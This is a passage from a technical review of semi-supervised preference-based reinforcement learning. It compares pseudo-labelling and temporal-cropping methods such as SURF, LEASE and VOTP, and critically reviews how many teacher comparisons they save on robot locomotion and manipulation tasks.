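One label from the teacher can do a lot to correct a confident mistake. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the teacher's label pushes with a strength of 0.99, as much as 99 pseudo-labels at the threshold. But the teacher has to see that pair or a similar one, and disagreement sampling rarely selects pairs on which all three reward models are confidently wrong in the same way. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses calibration directly for language models by fitting a curve from reward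 scores to the labelled choices before applying a threshold. It also restarts the reward model from random weights in each round.

### LEASE: filtering by agreement

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used pseudo-labels for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot practise in the simulator. To create extra clips for comparison, they trained an ensemble of neural networks, called transition models, on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then generated new behaviour by having the current policy choose actions and the transition models predict the resulting states.

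Three reward models, first trained on 100 labelled comparisons, predict the preference for each generated pair. The program keeps the pair if the average probability of the preferred clip exceeds one threshold and the standard deviation of the three probabilities is below another. If the models give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80, the average is 0.92 but the standard deviation is 0.087, above both limits that Liu and colleagues used (0.05 and 0.08). If they give 0.93, 0.92 and 0.92, the standard deviation is low enough to keep the pair, but the average is the same, so a filter on average probability alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

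The confidence threshold was 0.85 for walking and running robots and 0.95 for a simulated hand. At 0.95, the standard deviation limit of 0.08 rejects almost no further pairs, since even probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.85 have a standard deviation of only 0.07. The limit of 0.05 can still reject some.

On three tasks with the simulated hand, pseudo-labels were 85.4% accurate without a filter, 86.0% with the confidence filter and 87.4% with both filters. The gains reported in the paper's text don't match these figures. The description also doesn't make clear whether the figures cover only the labels that passed the filter or give each trained model's accuracy on all the recorded pairs. If they cover only the labels that passed, the reward models were badly calibrated, because at least 95% of the labels above a threshold of 0.95 should have been right. Otherwise, the figures don't test calibration.

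The best threshold varied by task. Liu and colleagues scored policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. When they raised the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, the score for the hand holding a pen rose from 127.0 to 130.6, but the score for one walking robot fell from 78.4 to 70.6. In SURF's tests, however, 0.95 was too lenient for the walker.

### A bound on the damage from wrong pseudo-labels

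Liu and colleagues also worked out how much wrong pseudo-labels can distort the loss. Let η be an upper limit on the share of wrong pseudo-labels and Ω an upper limit on the loss of any pair. A wrong label changes the loss of its pair by at most Ω, so the average loss on the pseudo-labelled pairs differs from its value under the true labels by at most ηΩ. Their theorem adds this term to a standard bound on how well a trained model performs on new pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

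expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + 4C + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2(N_l + N_u)) ).

Here N_l and N_u are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled pairs, and C, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the reward models could fit random noise. Adding unlabelled pairs shrinks the last term but leaves ηΩ unchanged, so it cannot make up for inaccurate pseudo-labels.

Liu and colleagues argue that the filter lowers η and also keeps Ω from becoming too large, since confident predictions have a small loss. The claim about Ω holds only if the predictions are right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, swapping the label of a pair changes its loss by the gap between the two summed rewards. A wrong pseudo-label therefore makes the loss look 2.94 too low at a probability of 0.95, and 4.60 too low at 0.99. A stricter threshold should let fewer mistakes through, but each one distorts the loss more.

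The bound doesn't give a useful guarantee at these error rates. If 12.6% of the labels that pass a threshold of 0.95 are wrong, ηΩ is at least 0.37. This term alone is more than half the loss of a model that gives every pair a probability of one half, which is 0.69. The proof also assumes that all pairs are independent draws from one distribution, but in LEASE the labelled pairs come from recordings and the unlabelled pairs from the transition models.

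### How much LEASE gained

Liu and colleagues trained policies with two offline learning algorithms, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), and averaged three runs. On six datasets of walking, hopping and running robots, CQL scored 59.4 with 100 labels, 64.4 with LEASE's pseudo-labels added, and 64.5 in earlier work with 2,000 labels. LEASE therefore nearly matched the earlier score with a twentieth of the labels, but the earlier work's method also scored 62.8 when Liu and colleagues gave it the same 100 labels. LEASE's gain over that baseline was 1.6 points, compared with 5.0 over CQL without pseudo-labels. One dataset accounted for 3.5 of the 5.0 points, and LEASE's score on it had a standard deviation of 18.

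With IQL on the same robots, LEASE scored 66.4, well below the 77.9 from training on 2,000 labels. With IQL on the simulated hand, LEASE scored 71.3 and training on 2,000 labels scored 70.1. Some of these tasks are poor tests of a reward model. On one hopping dataset, the earlier method scored 56.6 with 100 labels and 55.6 with 1,000, so accurate rewards evidently matter little there.

### VOTP: labels from video similarity

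SURF and LEASE use the reward model to label its own training data, which is risky when it has been trained on very few comparisons. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward model for labelling with a network trained on a large collection of instructional videos of people. The method, VOTP, renders each clip as a video, and the network turns the video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Similar videos tend to have similar embeddings.

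VOTP uses optimal transport to compare the clips of an unlabelled pair with those the teacher has judged. Optimal transport finds the plan for moving material from one set of places to another that minimises the total distance moved, weighted by the amount of material. Here the places are clips, and the distance between two clips is the distance between their embeddings. With ten labelled pairs, each of the 20 labelled clips sends out 1/20 of the material, and each clip of the unlabelled pair receives half. The optimal plan moves most of the material between clips that look alike.

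Let u and v be the unlabelled clips and T_iu the amount that labelled clip i sends to u. Let R_ij be 1 if the teacher preferred clip j to clip i, −1 if the teacher preferred i to j, and 0 if the two have no preference recorded between them. The score of the unlabelled pair is

S(u, v) = Σ_i Σ_j R_ij ( T_iu T_jv − T_iv T_ju ).

VOTP divides this by its largest possible value, so the resulting score lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means v is better, and VOTP discards pairs whose score is too close to zero.

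Suppose the only labelled pair is one in which the teacher preferred clip b to clip a. Each clip supplies half of the material. If u looks like a and v looks like b, the plan might move 0.4 from a to u, 0.4 from b to v, and 0.1 along each of the other two routes. The score is 2 × (0.16 − 0.01) = 0.30. Dividing by the maximum of 0.5 gives a normalised score of 0.6, and VOTP labels v as better. If the match is weaker and the amounts are 0.3 and 0.2, the normalised score is 0.2. That is enough for the walking and hopping robots, where the threshold was 0.15 or 0.2, but not for the simulated robot arm, where it was between 0.35 and 0.45.

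This score doesn't depend on the scale of the learned rewards, so it can't rise merely because the reward model has become more confident. The reward model's mistakes also can't feed back into its labels. The video network can still make systematic mistakes, for example by failing to detect a difference that matters to the teacher.

Luu and colleagues gave each method ten labelled pairs and a fixed dataset. VOTP also labelled candidates from 10,000 pairs for the walking and hopping robots and 50,000 for the robot arm. The researchers re-ran SURF with its official code under the same conditions, choosing between thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999. They tested whether rewards mattered in these datasets by training policies with every reward set to zero. The table shows averages over four datasets in each group, with five runs per dataset.

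| Source of the reward | Walking and hopping, score | Robot arm, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |
| Zero everywhere | 50.4 | 51.4% |
| Ten labels alone | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| SURF | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| LiRE | 83.2 | 64.0% |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| Scripted labels for every pair | 92.4 | 80.1% |

With only ten labels, SURF's pseudo-labels were unreliable. On one hopping dataset, SURF scored 9.3, compared with 36.5 for the labels alone, a drop that Luu and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. On one walking dataset, it scored 64.9, compared with 32.4 for the labels alone. On the robot arm, SURF's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of the labels alone, but only matched that of a policy with no reward. The reward model trained on the labels alone had evidently lowered the success rate there, and SURF only made up the loss. This is a harsher test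 than SURF's own, which used at least 50 comparisons and let the agent gather new experience.

VOTP performed nearly as well as the true reward in both groups. Its pseudo-labels were 90% to 99% accurate on six of the seven datasets measured, but only 67% accurate for sweeping an object into a hole. On that task, the policy still succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 46.6% with zero reward. The unlabelled pairs don't explain all of VOTP's advantage over using ten labels alone. LiRE, which arranges the labelled clips in a ranked list to extract more information from them, achieved most of the same improvement without pseudo-labels.

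Small tests with human teachers and a real robot arm gave similar results. When people supplied the ten labels, VOTP averaged 75.5 over seven datasets, compared with 78.6 with the scripted teacher. The robot arm learned to lift a banana using five human comparisons and to open a drawer using ten. With VOTP, it lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten, while training on the labels alone succeeded in five of ten attempts on each task.

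### Which methods train for consistency

Neither LEASE nor VOTP includes a loss that compares predictions on a clip and an altered copy of it. LEASE computes the loss on the same clips that produced the pseudo-label. Training on the label can still change an individual reward model's predictions, because the label comes from the average of three models. If that average favours σ¹ and one model gives σ¹ a probability of only 0.80, the loss pushes that model towards σ¹ with a strength of 0.20. This brings the models' predictions closer together, but it doesn't train each model to give the same prediction when its input is altered, as consistency regularisation does.

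VOTP's pseudo-labels come from a pretrained video network, not from the reward model itself. VOTP may still use something like temporal cropping, since its settings include a "subsample length" of 64 steps for clips of 100, and 42 for clips of 64. If the reward model trains on random stretches of those lengths, it learns to give part of a clip the label that the video network gave the whole. VOTP's success is therefore evidence for pseudo-labels from a pretrained network, but it doesn't show that consistency regularisation works.

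Some work on language models still uses SURF's combination. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) keeps only pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold and trains the model to hold the same preference when the text is altered without changing its meaning.

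## Which alterations of a behaviour leave the preference unchanged

Many alterations of a photograph leave its label unchanged because the label doesn't depend on the exact value of any one pixel. In SURF's experiments with camera images, each image has 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers. In most of its experiments, however, the agent receives a short list of physical quantities. For the two-legged walker, these are 24 numbers describing the directions of its body parts, the height of its torso and its speeds. Changing one of them can turn a standing robot into a crouching one. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that a small alteration is therefore much more likely to change the correct label for a clip than for an image.

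A preference label compares two clips, unlike an image label such as "cat", which describes a single photograph. The same alteration can therefore preserve the preference in one pair and reverse it in another. If an alteration lowers the true return of σ¹ by 2, the preference stays the same when σ¹ was ahead by 10 and reverses when it was ahead by 1.

Swapping the two clips and reversing the label always produces a correct new example, but it gives the reward model nothing new to learn. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) = 1 − P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) whatever the scores are. A model that gives the preferred clip a probability of 0.73 still does so after the swap, so the loss and gradient are unchanged. Swapping could help a network that takes both clips together and outputs a probability directly, since its outputs for the two orders need not add up to one.

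### Temporal cropping

Park and colleagues left the states alone and altered the clips in time. They assumed that a teacher would usually keep the same preference if the clips started slightly earlier or later, or were slightly shorter or longer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a pair of clips of 60 steps each.
2. Draw a length H′ between 45 and 55, to use for both clips.
3. Draw a starting point for each clip separately, between 0 and 60 − H′.
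4. Keep H′ consecutive steps of each clip from its starting point, and give the shorter pair the label of the original.

If H′ is 50, the new pair might be steps 3 to 52 of σ⁰ and steps 9 to 58 of σ¹. One pair has 1,441 possible crops, but they overlap heavily because each keeps at least three quarters of both clips.

The two crops have to be the same length because the Bradley-Terry model compares summed rewards. Suppose two clips both earn 0.5 at every step, so neither is better. Cropping one to 45 steps and the other to 55 would give sums of 22.5 and 27.5, and the model would assign a probability of 0.993 to the longer crop being preferred. Training would then change the rewards to correct a difference that came only from the cropping.

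According to *PbRL*, the teacher judges only 50 steps of each clip, and the program stores five extra steps on either side. A crop can include up to five steps that the teacher didn't judge and leave out up to ten that the teacher did. The same post reports that one of SURF's reviewers thought the assumption behind cropping was too strong, and that the reply cited cropping's success in image classification. That comparison is limited because a cropped clip can lose the moment that decided the preference, whereas a cropped photograph usually still shows enough of the object to identify it.

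The risk depends on when that moment occurs. The middle 30 steps of a clip appear in every possible crop. If the program draws all lengths and starting points with equal probability, the first and last steps each appear in only about one crop in ten.

### What cropping holds constant

A consistency loss for reward models could hold constant the preference between two clips, the summed reward of each clip, or the reward of each step. The table shows invented scores for a pair of three-step clips and two altered copies of the pair.

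| | Steps of σ⁰ | Steps of σ¹ | Sums | P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 and 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Copy A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.2 and 2.1 | 0.71 |
| Copy B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.5 | 0.71 |

A loss on the preference is zero for both copies. A loss on the summed rewards would penalise copy A, where both sums have risen by 0.6, but not copy B, where some of the reward has moved to the last step of σ¹. Only a loss on each step's reward would penalise copy B. The agent trains on the rewards of individual steps, so the error in copy B could affect what it learns to do.

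Cropping constrains only the preference. The reward model scores each step from that step's state and action alone, so a step has the same score in the crop as in the full clip, and there is no difference between the two scores to reduce. The sum of a clip's scores does change, but SURF has no loss that keeps it constant. Cropping works by changing which steps the label applies to, which makes it harder for the model to rely on a few steps near the end of a clip.

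Shortening the clips should change the probability of the preference. In the earlier example, where σ¹ led by the same amount at every step, cropping from 60 steps to 45 lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.97. A UDA-style loss would use 0.99 as the target for the cropped pair and penalise the difference, even though it results from the shorter length. Increasing this lead equally at every step wouldn't remove the mismatch, because the probability for the full clips would rise too. SURF's hard label avoids the problem because its target is 1 for both lengths.

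### Scaling, noise and longer crops

Park and colleagues compared cropping with two state alterations that Laskin and colleagues used in 2020 to train policies. Random amplitude scaling multiplies the state by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. The other adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both use the same random draw for every step of a clip. Park and colleagues added each alteration to PEBBLE, without pseudo-labels, and trained the two-legged walker with 100 comparisons and five runs per alteration.

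Scaling improved on plain PEBBLE, but cropping helped more. Noise made the results worse. Adding scaling or noise to cropping gave no further gain.

Park and colleagues suggest that the noise made the inputs too unreliable, which is plausible given how large the noise was. Fourteen of the walker's 24 numbers describe directions and lie between −1 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 can easily reverse their signs. Scaling by 0.8 preserves the signs and proportions; for example, −0.5 becomes −0.4. Less noise might have been harmless, but the comparison covers only one noise level.

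They also varied the cropping range, defined as half the difference between the longest and shortest crop. The range was 5 in the main experiments, and they tested 2, 5, 10 and 20 on the same task, again without pseudo-labels. All four improved on PEBBLE, although 20 did slightly worse than 10. If the crops were centred on 50 steps, as in the main experiments, a range of 20 means lengths from 30 to 70. Walking may be an easy case for such large changes because it repeats the same movement, so any stretch of a clip looks much like the rest, whereas a robot arm pressing a button does so only once.

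*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method, QPA, that keeps SURF's cropping but drops its pseudo-labels. QPA makes 20 cropped pairs from each labelled pair, whereas SURF makes one each time the pair comes up in training. With the same number of comparisons, QPA beat SURF on all six locomotion tasks tested. This improvement can't be attributed to cropping alone, because QPA also chooses the pairs the teacher compares from recent behaviour and trains the policy more heavily on that behaviour. When the researchers added these changes to PEBBLE one after another, cropping helped in most cases but not all.

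### Whether SURF is consistency regularisation

Park and colleagues write that cropping gives SURF the benefits of consistency regularisation, citing UDA and FixMatch. Two later papers class SURF as pseudo-labelling. Kang and colleagues contrast it with three methods that use consistency regularisation, including FixMatch, while *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes SURF's cropping as consistency regularisation.

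SURF's published algorithm crops both the labelled and the unlabelled pairs. It labels the unlabelled pairs from the full clips before cropping them, much as FixMatch does with its lightly and heavily altered images. Kang and colleagues describe cropping as a way to augment labelled data, and if SURF cropped only the labelled pairs, it would be pseudo-labelling with ordinary augmentation. The commands that Park and colleagues published with their code fit the published algorithm. They set a confidence threshold and the ratio of unlabelled to labelled pairs, but no weight for a separate loss on disagreement.

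SURF is therefore consistency regularisation in the same sense as FixMatch, but it has no UDA-style term that measures the difference between two predictions. Suppose the model gives σ¹ a probability of 0.90 on the full clips and 0.60 on the crops. A UDA-style loss with a threshold of 0.8 and no sharpening would push the crop prediction up with a strength of 0.30. SURF would ignore the pair, because 0.90 is below its threshold. But once a pair passes the threshold, SURF's hard label pushes the crop prediction towards certainty even if the two predictions agree.

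Even without unlabelled pairs, cropping improved PEBBLE on the walker and on two robot-arm tasks, opening a window and hammering a nail. It worked as ordinary augmentation, giving the reward model more examples with the teacher's labels. Adding pseudo-labels improved the results further on all three tasks.

Some published results for "SURF" omit cropping. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes reward functions and people choose between videos of the resulting behaviour. The paper compares this method with a version of SURF that doesn't crop. The clips are complete episodes of different lengths, and the length may affect which episode is better. For example, if an episode ends when the robot falls, a short episode indicates failure, and cropping both episodes to the same length would hide that. Without cropping, SURF computes the loss on the same clips that produced the pseudo-label, so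 it is plain pseudo-labelling.

### Losses that penalise disagreement directly

Kang and colleagues also tested a loss that compares two predictions. If x̂ and x̃ are two altered copies of the same pair and P is the predicted preference, the loss is

[ P(x̂) − P(x̃) ]².

The method uses no pseudo-labels, so it can be applied to any unlabelled pair. The copies were made by random scaling between 0.995 and 1.005, a range one fortieth as wide as the one Park and colleagues used.

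This loss did at least as well as pseudo-labelling on the walker and the four-legged robot, but poorly on opening a window and pressing a button. FixMatch and a third consistency method showed the same pattern when used with the same scaling. Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results to what they call the similarity trap, where nearly identical clips should get opposite preferences. The experiment had three runs per task. It altered only the states, so it doesn't show how a direct penalty would work with cropping.

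An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, penalised disagreement between clips that overlap in time. They trained a network to predict preferences directly, using 100 to 500 human comparisons per task. Without a penalty, its preferences between two almost identical clips could vary greatly, although a person would hardly be able to tell the clips apart. For a clip σ and a copy σ′ that starts a few steps earlier or later in the same recording, they added the loss

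ν · E[ ( P(σ ≻ σ′) − 0.5 )² ],

where ν is a weight. The clips come from unlabelled recordings, so the penalty requires no further comparisons.

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, P is 0.5 only when the two clips have equal summed reward, so this penalty would keep that sum the same for both. If σ′ starts three steps later than σ, it drops the first three steps of σ and adds three new ones at the end, and the penalty pushes the model to give the dropped steps and the added steps the same total reward. The target is soft and applies only to a clip and its own shifted copy, so it has no direct effect on the preference between two unrelated clips.

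An and colleagues varied the penalty's weight on only one dataset, recordings of a hopping robot, and found that the penalty was important for good performance there. The penalty also improved earlier methods that learn a reward model, though these still did worse than the direct method. People provided the labels in the main experiments, so the results are better evidence about human preferences than SURF's, which came from a scripted teacher.

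Other methods constrain the reward of each step. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) adds a smoothness loss, the mean squared difference in reward between neighbouring steps. *SPLASH!* (2025) penalises the absolute difference between neighbouring steps and also any change in that difference from one step to the next. Suppose four steps score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The absolute differences add up to 0.3, and the second penalty is zero because they are all equal. If the scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the absolute differences still add up to 0.3, but the second penalty is also 0.3 before weighting. The squared loss alone distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.01 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

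*SPLASH!* includes smoothness penalties because it trains on recordings with many steps left out. The preference loss can't adjust the rewards of the missing states, so the penalties have to constrain them instead. But neighbouring steps are different moments of behaviour, not altered copies of one moment, and their true rewards can differ sharply. When a robot arm drops an object, for instance, the correct reward may fall within a single step, and a smoothness penalty would discourage the model from learning that change.

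### Camera images

When the agent sees camera images, the usual image augmentations can be used again. For example, shifting the whole picture by a few pixels doesn't change how well the robot walks. Park and colleagues left combining such augmentations with temporal cropping to future work. They used milder cropping for two of their three image tasks, the walker and the four-legged robot, where crops lasted 48 to 52 steps out of 54. The cheetah kept the original setting of 45 to 55 out of 60.

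*DecisionNCE* (2024), which presents a method that learns to score videos against written instructions, lists random cropping and resizing of the picture among its training settings. The method calculates a clip's total reward from how well the change between its first and last frames matches the instruction. Cropping the picture usually leaves the movement visible, but cropping the clip in time would replace one or both of those frames and could change the score considerably.

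Image augmentations can also improve an agent for reasons that have little to do with preferences. One NeurIPS reviewer of Laskin and colleagues' work on augmentation attributed its success with images mainly to the benefit for convolutional networks, and considered the results with state inputs less significant. To show that an image augmentation improves reward learning, an experiment would have to apply it when training the reward model but not when training the policy.

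## How many comparisons were saved when the teacher made no mistakes

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and three locomotion tasks, using a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. They ran each method five times per task and gave SURF and PEBBLE the same number of comparisons, which was 100 or 1,000 for the locomotion tasks and between 400 and 10,000 for the arm tasks. SURF did better than PEBBLE on all nine tasks. On four of the six arm tasks, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward.

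### A sixfold saving on one task

The best-known result comes from Window Open, in which the arm has to slide a window open. With 400 comparisons, SURF matched training on the true reward, while PEBBLE stayed far below it. Park and colleagues write that PEBBLE needs 2,500 comparisons to match it, about six times as many. At the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments, 400 comparisons would take 20 to 33 minutes and 2,500 would take two to three and a half hours.

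However, the figure of 2,500 comparisons comes from the original PEBBLE experiments, where each clip had only 10 steps, so those comparisons covered 50,000 steps of behaviour. SURF's 400 comparisons covered 40,000 steps if the teacher judged 50 steps of each clip, or 48,000 if the teacher judged 60. SURF's teacher therefore judged nearly as much behaviour in far fewer comparisons, so some of the sixfold saving may come from longer clips.

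The comparison at equal budgets avoids most of this problem, because PEBBLE had 50-step clips there too. The paper's introduction describes an arm task on which, with a few hundred comparisons, SURF reached a success rate of nearly 100% and PEBBLE about 50%. A smaller mismatch may remain, because the published settings list 60-step clips for SURF before cropping. Each answer covered 20% more behaviour than in PEBBLE if the teacher judged all 60 steps, but the same amount if the teacher judged only 50, as the blog post *PbRL* reports.

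Park and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons on the two-legged walker. SURF beat PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons, and its lead was largest with 50 and 100. They repeated the three locomotion tasks with camera images, training the policy with DrQ-v2, a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for images. SURF again did better than PEBBLE, and on the walker, SURF with 200 comparisons came close to DrQ-v2 trained on the true reward.

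### What the component tests leave open

SURF adds pseudo-labels and temporal cropping to PEBBLE, and either could explain the gain. Park and colleagues tested them separately and together, using 100 comparisons for the walker, 400 for Window Open and 10,000 for hammering a nail. Each alone improved on PEBBLE, and the combination did best on all three tasks.

These tests show that both parts help, but they don't isolate the effect of consistency regularisation. Measuring that effect requires comparing two versions of SURF that differ only in whether they crop the unlabelled pairs. The table lists the possible versions.

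| | No unlabelled pairs | Unlabelled pairs, full clips | Unlabelled pairs, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs in full | PEBBLE | Pseudo-labels alone | Not run |
| Labelled pairs cropped | Cropping alone | Not run | SURF |

Neither row has both of its last two cells filled. Compared with pseudo-labels alone, SURF adds cropping of both the labelled and unlabelled pairs, and cropping the labelled pairs already helped without any pseudo-labels. Compared with cropping alone, SURF adds both the unlabelled pairs and their crops. All of SURF's gain could therefore come from ordinary augmentation of the labelled pairs plus plain pseudo-labelling. Comparing pseudo-labels alone with a version that cropped only the unlabelled pairs would have shown whether cropping those pairs helps.

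SURF's published commands train the reward model for longer. This is another possible confound, because the paper doesn't include a version of PEBBLE with the same training limit.

### Locomotion and robot-arm tasks in other laboratories

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues ran SURF and PEBBLE ten times on each of five tasks, with the original papers' settings and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. Their score is the agent's return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. A method that learns faster can therefore score higher even if its final performance is no better.

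They also ran PEBBLE with several other budgets, so we can estimate how many comparisons SURF saved. The last column below gives the number PEBBLE would need to reach SURF's score, by straight-line interpolation between PEBBLE's scores at neighbouring budgets.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | PEBBLE would need about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 170 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 680 |
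| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 160 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 900 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 150 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 150 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 3,200 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 13,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 8,600 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 18,000 |

SURF's advantage is clearest on locomotion with 50 comparisons, where it did about as well as PEBBLE would with three times as many. With 500 comparisons, PEBBLE would need only 1.4 times as many to match SURF on the walker and 1.8 times as many on the quadruped. On the cheetah, SURF did worse than PEBBLE with 500 comparisons, because it scored no higher than with 50 while PEBBLE more than doubled its score. These estimates are rough because the runs varied a lot, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.29. The gains on Button Press, on the walker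 with 500 comparisons and on the quadruped with 50 are small enough to be due to chance.

The threefold reduction in comparisons on locomotion saves a person little time, since a hundred comparisons take five to eight minutes. On Sweep Into, where the arm pushes an object into a hole, SURF's saving of 8,000 comparisons would save a person 7 to 11 hours. But PEBBLE's score of 0.28 on that task looks unluckily low. When Metcalf and colleagues made the teacher call near-equal clips a tie and changed nothing else about it, PEBBLE scored 0.45 with the same number of comparisons, close to SURF's 0.48.

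Clip length may also affect the robot-arm results. The listed clip length for Meta-World is 25 steps, which is too short for SURF's usual crops of 45 to 55 steps. If SURF kept its own 60-step clips, its teacher judged more than twice as much behaviour per comparison as it would have with 25-step clips.

*Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) covered more tasks, with five runs each. Its figures are the trained agent's return for the first four tasks and its success rate for the rest, with 95% confidence intervals.

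| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 ± 136 | 83 ± 45 |
| Walker | 100 | 174 ± 100 | 202 ± 95 |
| Cheetah | 200 | 583 ± 68 | 643 ± 84 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 350 ± 229 | 551 ± 211 |
| Opening a window | 200 | 34% ± 37 | 14% ± 20 |
| Locking a door | 500 | 38% ± 30 | 70% ± 32 |
| Unlocking a door | 500 | 42% ± 34 | 20% ± 35 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 4% ± 7 | 20% ± 35 |
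| Hammering a nail | 7,500 | 10% ± 14 | 0% |

SURF was ahead on five tasks and behind on four, and the intervals overlap in every row. It was ahead on the walker, cheetah and quadruped, which fits the earlier results. On the arm tasks, the average success rate was 25.6% for PEBBLE and 24.8% for SURF. Two of these tasks, hammering and Window Open, also appear in SURF's component tests. On hammering, SURF never succeeded at the end of training with 7,500 comparisons, although Park and colleagues had reported a clear gain with 10,000. On Window Open, it did worse than PEBBLE with 200 comparisons, half of the original budget.

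Muslimani and Taylor's conditions differed from the original ones in ways that could have affected SURF. They gave every method the same 50,000 initial steps of random behaviour that their own method received. They used a confidence threshold of 0.99 throughout, while Park and colleagues had used 0.999 on the cheetah and Window Open. They also replaced the output layer that keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1 with one that has no upper limit. Without that limit, the gap in predicted reward between two clips can grow until almost any pair passes the threshold. They tried both output layers and kept whichever gave better final performance, so the change probably didn't disadvantage SURF overall.

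The most recent re-run, in *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is also the least favourable to SURF. It compared the methods on three locomotion tasks and three arm tasks, with five runs each, and divided each score by that of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. PEBBLE averaged 0.70 on locomotion and SURF 0.55; on the arm tasks, they averaged 0.36 and 0.31.

Two of the arm tasks, Button Press and Window Open, had unusually small budgets of 100 comparisons each, while Sweep Into had 4,000. The small budgets may explain why both methods did badly on the arm, but they can't explain the locomotion result. The locomotion budgets were 100 for the cheetah, 200 for the walker and 1,000 for the quadruped, all within the range where Park and colleagues had found an advantage. Bai and colleagues used the public code for SURF and PEBBLE and gave all methods the same network and shared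 settings, which could suit one method better than another.

Their own method suggests one reason why pseudo-labels might do harm. STAR trains the reward model towards a probability of 1 − ε for the preferred clip instead of 1. Training then settles at a finite gap between the summed rewards of the two clips:

R¹ − R⁰ = ln( (1 − ε) / ε ).

With ε = 0.01, the gap is 4.60. SURF with a threshold of 0.99 learns from an unlabelled pair only once the gap exceeds 4.60, and then widens it. When Bai and colleagues removed the limit from STAR, the return on the cheetah fell from 714 to 609. They didn't add the limit to SURF, so the test supports the idea that overconfidence lowers returns but doesn't show that it caused SURF's low scores.

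None of these re-runs tested Window Open with 400 comparisons, so they don't directly confirm or refute the sixfold saving. The *ICPL* experiments don't add evidence about the full method either, because their version of SURF left out cropping and can only test pseudo-labels.

### Irrelevant inputs

A robot in a home would receive much more information than the short lists of physical quantities in these re-runs, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one task. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by adding random numbers to the state. The walker's 24 numbers became 241, so 90% of the input was noise. The share was also 90% for the cheetah and the pole on a cart, and 70% for the quadruped and a humanoid robot that has to stand up. The budgets ranged from 400 to 10,000 comparisons,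 with 14 runs per method.

Muslimani and colleagues reported that PEBBLE performed about as well as SURF under these conditions. The way cropping works may explain why. A crop removes whole steps from a clip but leaves every number in the remaining steps unchanged, including the noise, so it can't directly teach the reward model which inputs to ignore. Replacing the irrelevant numbers with new random ones could do so, but the designer would have to know which numbers are irrelevant.

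Muslimani and colleagues instead identify the useful inputs during training. Their method, R2N, starts by removing 80% of the connections from the inputs to the first layer of the reward model. After every 100 updates, it removes the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number of new ones where they would reduce the loss fastest. Over time, more of the connections lead from relevant inputs. R2N does the same for the policy's networks.

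Adding R2N improved PEBBLE, SURF and a third method on all five tasks, and in almost half of these 15 cases the final return rose by 50% or more. On the cheetah task, applying R2N to the reward model alone did significantly worse than applying it to both the reward model and the policy. Part of the difficulty with noisy inputs is therefore in learning the policy, and better use of comparisons can't help with that part.

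### Who ran the comparisons

All four groups were presenting their own methods and hoped to beat SURF, so they had little reason to search for its best settings. SURF also has more settings to tune than PEBBLE, including the threshold, the weight of the unlabelled loss and the range of crop lengths. Most of the groups built their methods on PEBBLE, so they probably knew its code better. Low scores for SURF relative to PEBBLE may partly reflect less careful tuning.

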